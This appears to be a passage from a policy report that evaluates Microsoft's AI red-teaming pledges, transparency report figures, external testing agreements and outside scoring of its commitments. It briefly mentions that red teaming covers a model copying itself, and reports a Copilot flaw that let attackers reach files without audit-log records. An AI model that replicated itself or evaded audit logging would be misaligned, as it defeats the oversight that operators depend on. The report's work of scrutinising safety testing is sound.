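The red team seems to have influenced how Microsoft handled Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft was considering whether to offer it to customers of Azure, its cloud platform. In July 2025, the month the model was released, xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X. The Verge reported that summer that the results of Microsoft's own red teaming had made the company cautious about Grok 4. Microsoft had added the previous version, Grok 3, to Azure in May with much less hesitation.

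The story relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission about India. If it is accurate, none of the three failures had occurred by then, because the testers found problems and the people in charge of the release slowed down. Microsoft later made Grok 4 available on Azure at the end of September 2025. Judging that decision would require knowing what the red team found and how much of it Microsoft's filters could contain, since a company hosting another developer's model can restrict access and screen its outputs but usually can't retrain it.

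## What Microsoft promised about red teaming, and what can be checked

Microsoft made its main public promises about red teaming in July 2023, five months after it launched Bing Chat. It joined six other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, in making voluntary commitments to the White House, and it also made a broader pledge of its own. Red teaming happens out of public view, so outsiders can check these promises only against what Microsoft publishes or what other testers report.

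### The commitments of July 2023

The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to develop a detailed red-teaming program, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a new model "within scope". They would pay particular attention to five kinds of risk:

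- lowering the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model making copies of itself
- societal harms such as bias and discrimination

Where the commitments refer to particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4. They therefore did not cover GPT-4 itself or Microsoft's small Phi models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed this test to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. This would be a much lower threshold for Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI for its frontier models, because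 a new Microsoft model could meet it without matching GPT-4. It is unclear whether the change also applied to the companies that had signed in July.

The commitments came with no deadline, inspector or penalty. The White House called them a first step and said managing AI's risks would require new laws and enforcement. But the commitments include two promises about disclosure, which are easier to check than promises about testing. The companies agreed to describe their red-teaming procedures in transparency reports. They also agreed to publish, for each significant new model in scope, the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether it was fit to deploy.

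Microsoft's own pledge covered more systems. In August 2023, the company wrote that it had recently committed to "independent red teaming before deployment" for all high-risk AI systems, a commitment announced by its president, Brad Smith. The pledge applies to finished products as well as models, and it depends on how risky a system is rather than how powerful it is, so a less powerful model inside a medical product could qualify. However, Microsoft decides which systems are high-risk, and it did not say what the testers would be independent of.

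### What "independent" means

In its October 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described two kinds of independent testing. It planned for its own AI Red Team, "an expert group independent to base model or product groups", to test generative AI products rated high risk. It was also preparing for "one or more independent experts" from outside the company to test highly capable foundation models that it might train itself. Those tests would take place before release and cover dangerous capabilities in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

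The pledge about high-risk products therefore seems to mean testing by a separate team inside Microsoft. Outside testing was for a much smaller group of models, some of which might never exist. Microsoft's first transparency report, published in May 2024, supports this reading. It described red teaming of high-risk generative applications "by experts independent from the product team", while Microsoft was still building the capacity for third-party tests of highly capable models. Anyone who read only the August 2023 post could reasonably have expected more outside testing.

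The red team's independence from the product team is valuable, but both teams work for Microsoft, which decides what the public learns about the results. Outside testers with the right to publish would help, but neither of the 2023 promises gives them that right.

Microsoft has also changed how it describes the systems its AI Red Team tests. The 2023 pledge covered "all high-risk AI systems", but the 2025 transparency report refers to "our highest risk AI systems and models", and the 2026 report refers to "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". This may just be loose drafting, because Microsoft still said in its 2025 filing with the OECD that the team tests whatever the company designates as high risk. But without a definition of "high risk" or a list of the systems that qualify, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft has kept the pledge.

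### The Seoul commitments and the White House commitments today

In May 2024, Microsoft and 15 other organizations made a further set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul. According to Wang and colleagues, these were meant to improve risk management, accountability and transparency to outsiders. Microsoft says its Frontier Governance Framework originated in these commitments. The framework includes published risk levels and a promise to pause, which give outsiders more to hold Microsoft to than a general promise to red-team.

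The White House commitments still appear to be in force, though perhaps only in name. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the voluntary commitments "were not undone". The companies had intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The EU, California and New York now have rules for frontier AI, so Microsoft could argue that this condition has been met. The commitments don't specify whether state or foreign law would count.

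Microsoft seems to pay less attention to the July White House commitments now. In its 2023 statement to the UK government, it marked which of its practices related to each commitment. It doesn't mention the commitments in the main text of its 2026 transparency report.

### What the transparency reports count

Microsoft also promised in July 2023 to publish an annual report on its responsible AI program, and it has kept that promise, with reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The last two provide these counts:

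| What Microsoft counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Red Team operations | 2024 | 67 |
| AI Red Team operations | 2025 | more than 100 |
| Pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive Uses reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 |

The AI Red Team's output, counted in operations, grew by about half in a year. An operation is one red-teaming project on a model, product or feature. The Sensitive Uses team has also become busier. Nearly a quarter of the about 1,900 cases it has handled since 2019 came in the latest 12 months.

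Dividing the reviews by the operations gives roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, or 4%. This isn't a coverage rate, partly because the two periods overlap by only six months. One operation can also serve many releases, since a test of a model may reveal weaknesses that affect every Copilot feature built on it. A single product may need several operations, and the team runs some operations purely as research, such as its 2024 work on how to red-team agents.

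Microsoft's pledge covered only high-risk systems, so even a true coverage rate for all releases wouldn't show whether the company had kept it. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many systems Microsoft rated high risk and how many of those an independent team tested before deployment. The Sensitive Uses count is a poor substitute for the number of high-risk systems, because that review has its own criteria and nearly 30% of the latest cases were custom systems for particular customers.

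Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that its AI Red Team's operations in 2024 included "every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service" and every Phi model released. This claim is more useful than any of the totals because a single flagship model that had skipped red teaming would disprove it. The 2026 report gives a higher number of operations but makes no such claim about a whole group of models, so it is harder to check on this point.

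### What the reports leave out

In the 2026 report, Microsoft doesn't say how many releases it delayed or refused because of red teaming. It also doesn't say how many failures the AI Red Team found, how serious they were, or how many remained unfixed at launch. Readers can't tell from the published count of operations whether product teams acted on the findings or whether red teaming stopped any launches.

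Microsoft could publish more of this, because it already publishes similar figures about problems that people report to it. In 2025 its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Of these cases, Microsoft judged that 28% were not vulnerabilities, 21% involved the disclosure of information, and 13% involved what it calls "AI-derived harm".

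Microsoft has good reason to be more careful with the red team's findings, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding yearly totals by severity, or the share of serious findings that Microsoft fixed before launch. Some of the tracking should also be getting easier. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source tool that turns red team findings into tests developers can rerun automatically as they change an agent. These tests can show whether an old failure has come back.

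The 2025 report includes some evidence about results. Microsoft wrote that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This is encouraging, but the claim depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident, and a harmful answer to one user might not qualify.

Outsiders also still find problems in released products. In one case in the 2026 report, external researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to access files without leaving a record in the usual audit logs. Microsoft analyzed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. Microsoft doesn't say whether the AI Red Team had tested for this.

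### Who tests from outside

Microsoft has made clear progress on external testing since 2024, when it was still building the capacity. In the year covered by the 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that specialize in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This work is the closest match to the external half of the White House commitment. But Microsoft doesn't say in the report's main text which products these testers examined, what they found or whether they finished before release.

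Some of the access now goes to government bodies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements in May 2026 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both agreements include testing Microsoft's frontier models and safeguards. The US agreement also includes developing shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing. The UK agreement includes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations.

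Microsoft's announcement doesn't say when its models would be tested, but Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the US agreement allows the government to evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may also hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, which lets testers see what the model itself can do. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), US officials hope to identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before the models are widely used.

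These agreements matter more for independence than anything Microsoft promised in 2023, because they let people whom the company neither employs nor pays examine unreleased systems. They still fall short of outside control. None of these accounts describes a duty to submit every frontier model or a government power to stop a release.

The External Red Team Alliance, which Microsoft announced in July 2026, has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents. The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs choose their own research and don't owe Microsoft any particular result. That protects the researchers' independence, but also means they don't have to test a Microsoft product. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, said in the announcement that such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but Microsoft itself did not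 promise the labs access to unreleased systems.

The second part is a network of specialists, such as experts in a particular language or type of attack, who can take part directly in red teaming. This could give more outsiders early access. Microsoft was still building the network in July, and it did not say how many people would join or whether they could publish what they found. For now, the 18 labs are better described as recipients of research funding than as additional testers of Microsoft's products.

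### How outsiders scored Microsoft

Wang and colleagues provide the most thorough outside assessment of how well companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on a final score.

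Microsoft scored 73% overall, fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and well above the average of 53%. It scored only 33% on red teaming, slightly below the average of 35%. It got credit for internal red teaming but not for external red teaming or for covering all the risks listed in the commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100% on red teaming, so the indicators could be met.

A low score doesn't prove that Microsoft failed to do the testing. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing the evidence, and that most of the commitments did not require publication. Outside red teams helped test Copilot Voice, which Microsoft released in 2024, but the company got no credit for external red teaming. The researchers scored each company mainly on its flagship model, and a test of one product would not show that Microsoft used outside experts for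 every major model release.

This objection is weaker for red teaming than for most of the other commitments, though, because the companies had explicitly promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures. If Microsoft had a regular procedure for external red teaming by the end of 2024, it should have described it. Microsoft reported in May 2024 that it was still building this capacity, which suggests that it probably had no such procedure yet.

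The method can also produce scores that are too high. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had contradicted them elsewhere, and they excluded leaks and news reports. The unapproved trial of GPT-4 in India, for example, could not have lowered Microsoft's score.

The results are about two years old, and Microsoft would probably do better today. For example, it got no credit in 2024 for sharing information with government, while OpenAI and Anthropic got credit because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI appears to be of the same kind. Microsoft might also earn the point for external red teaming if it published which models the ten general testing firms and the specialist institutes had tested before release.
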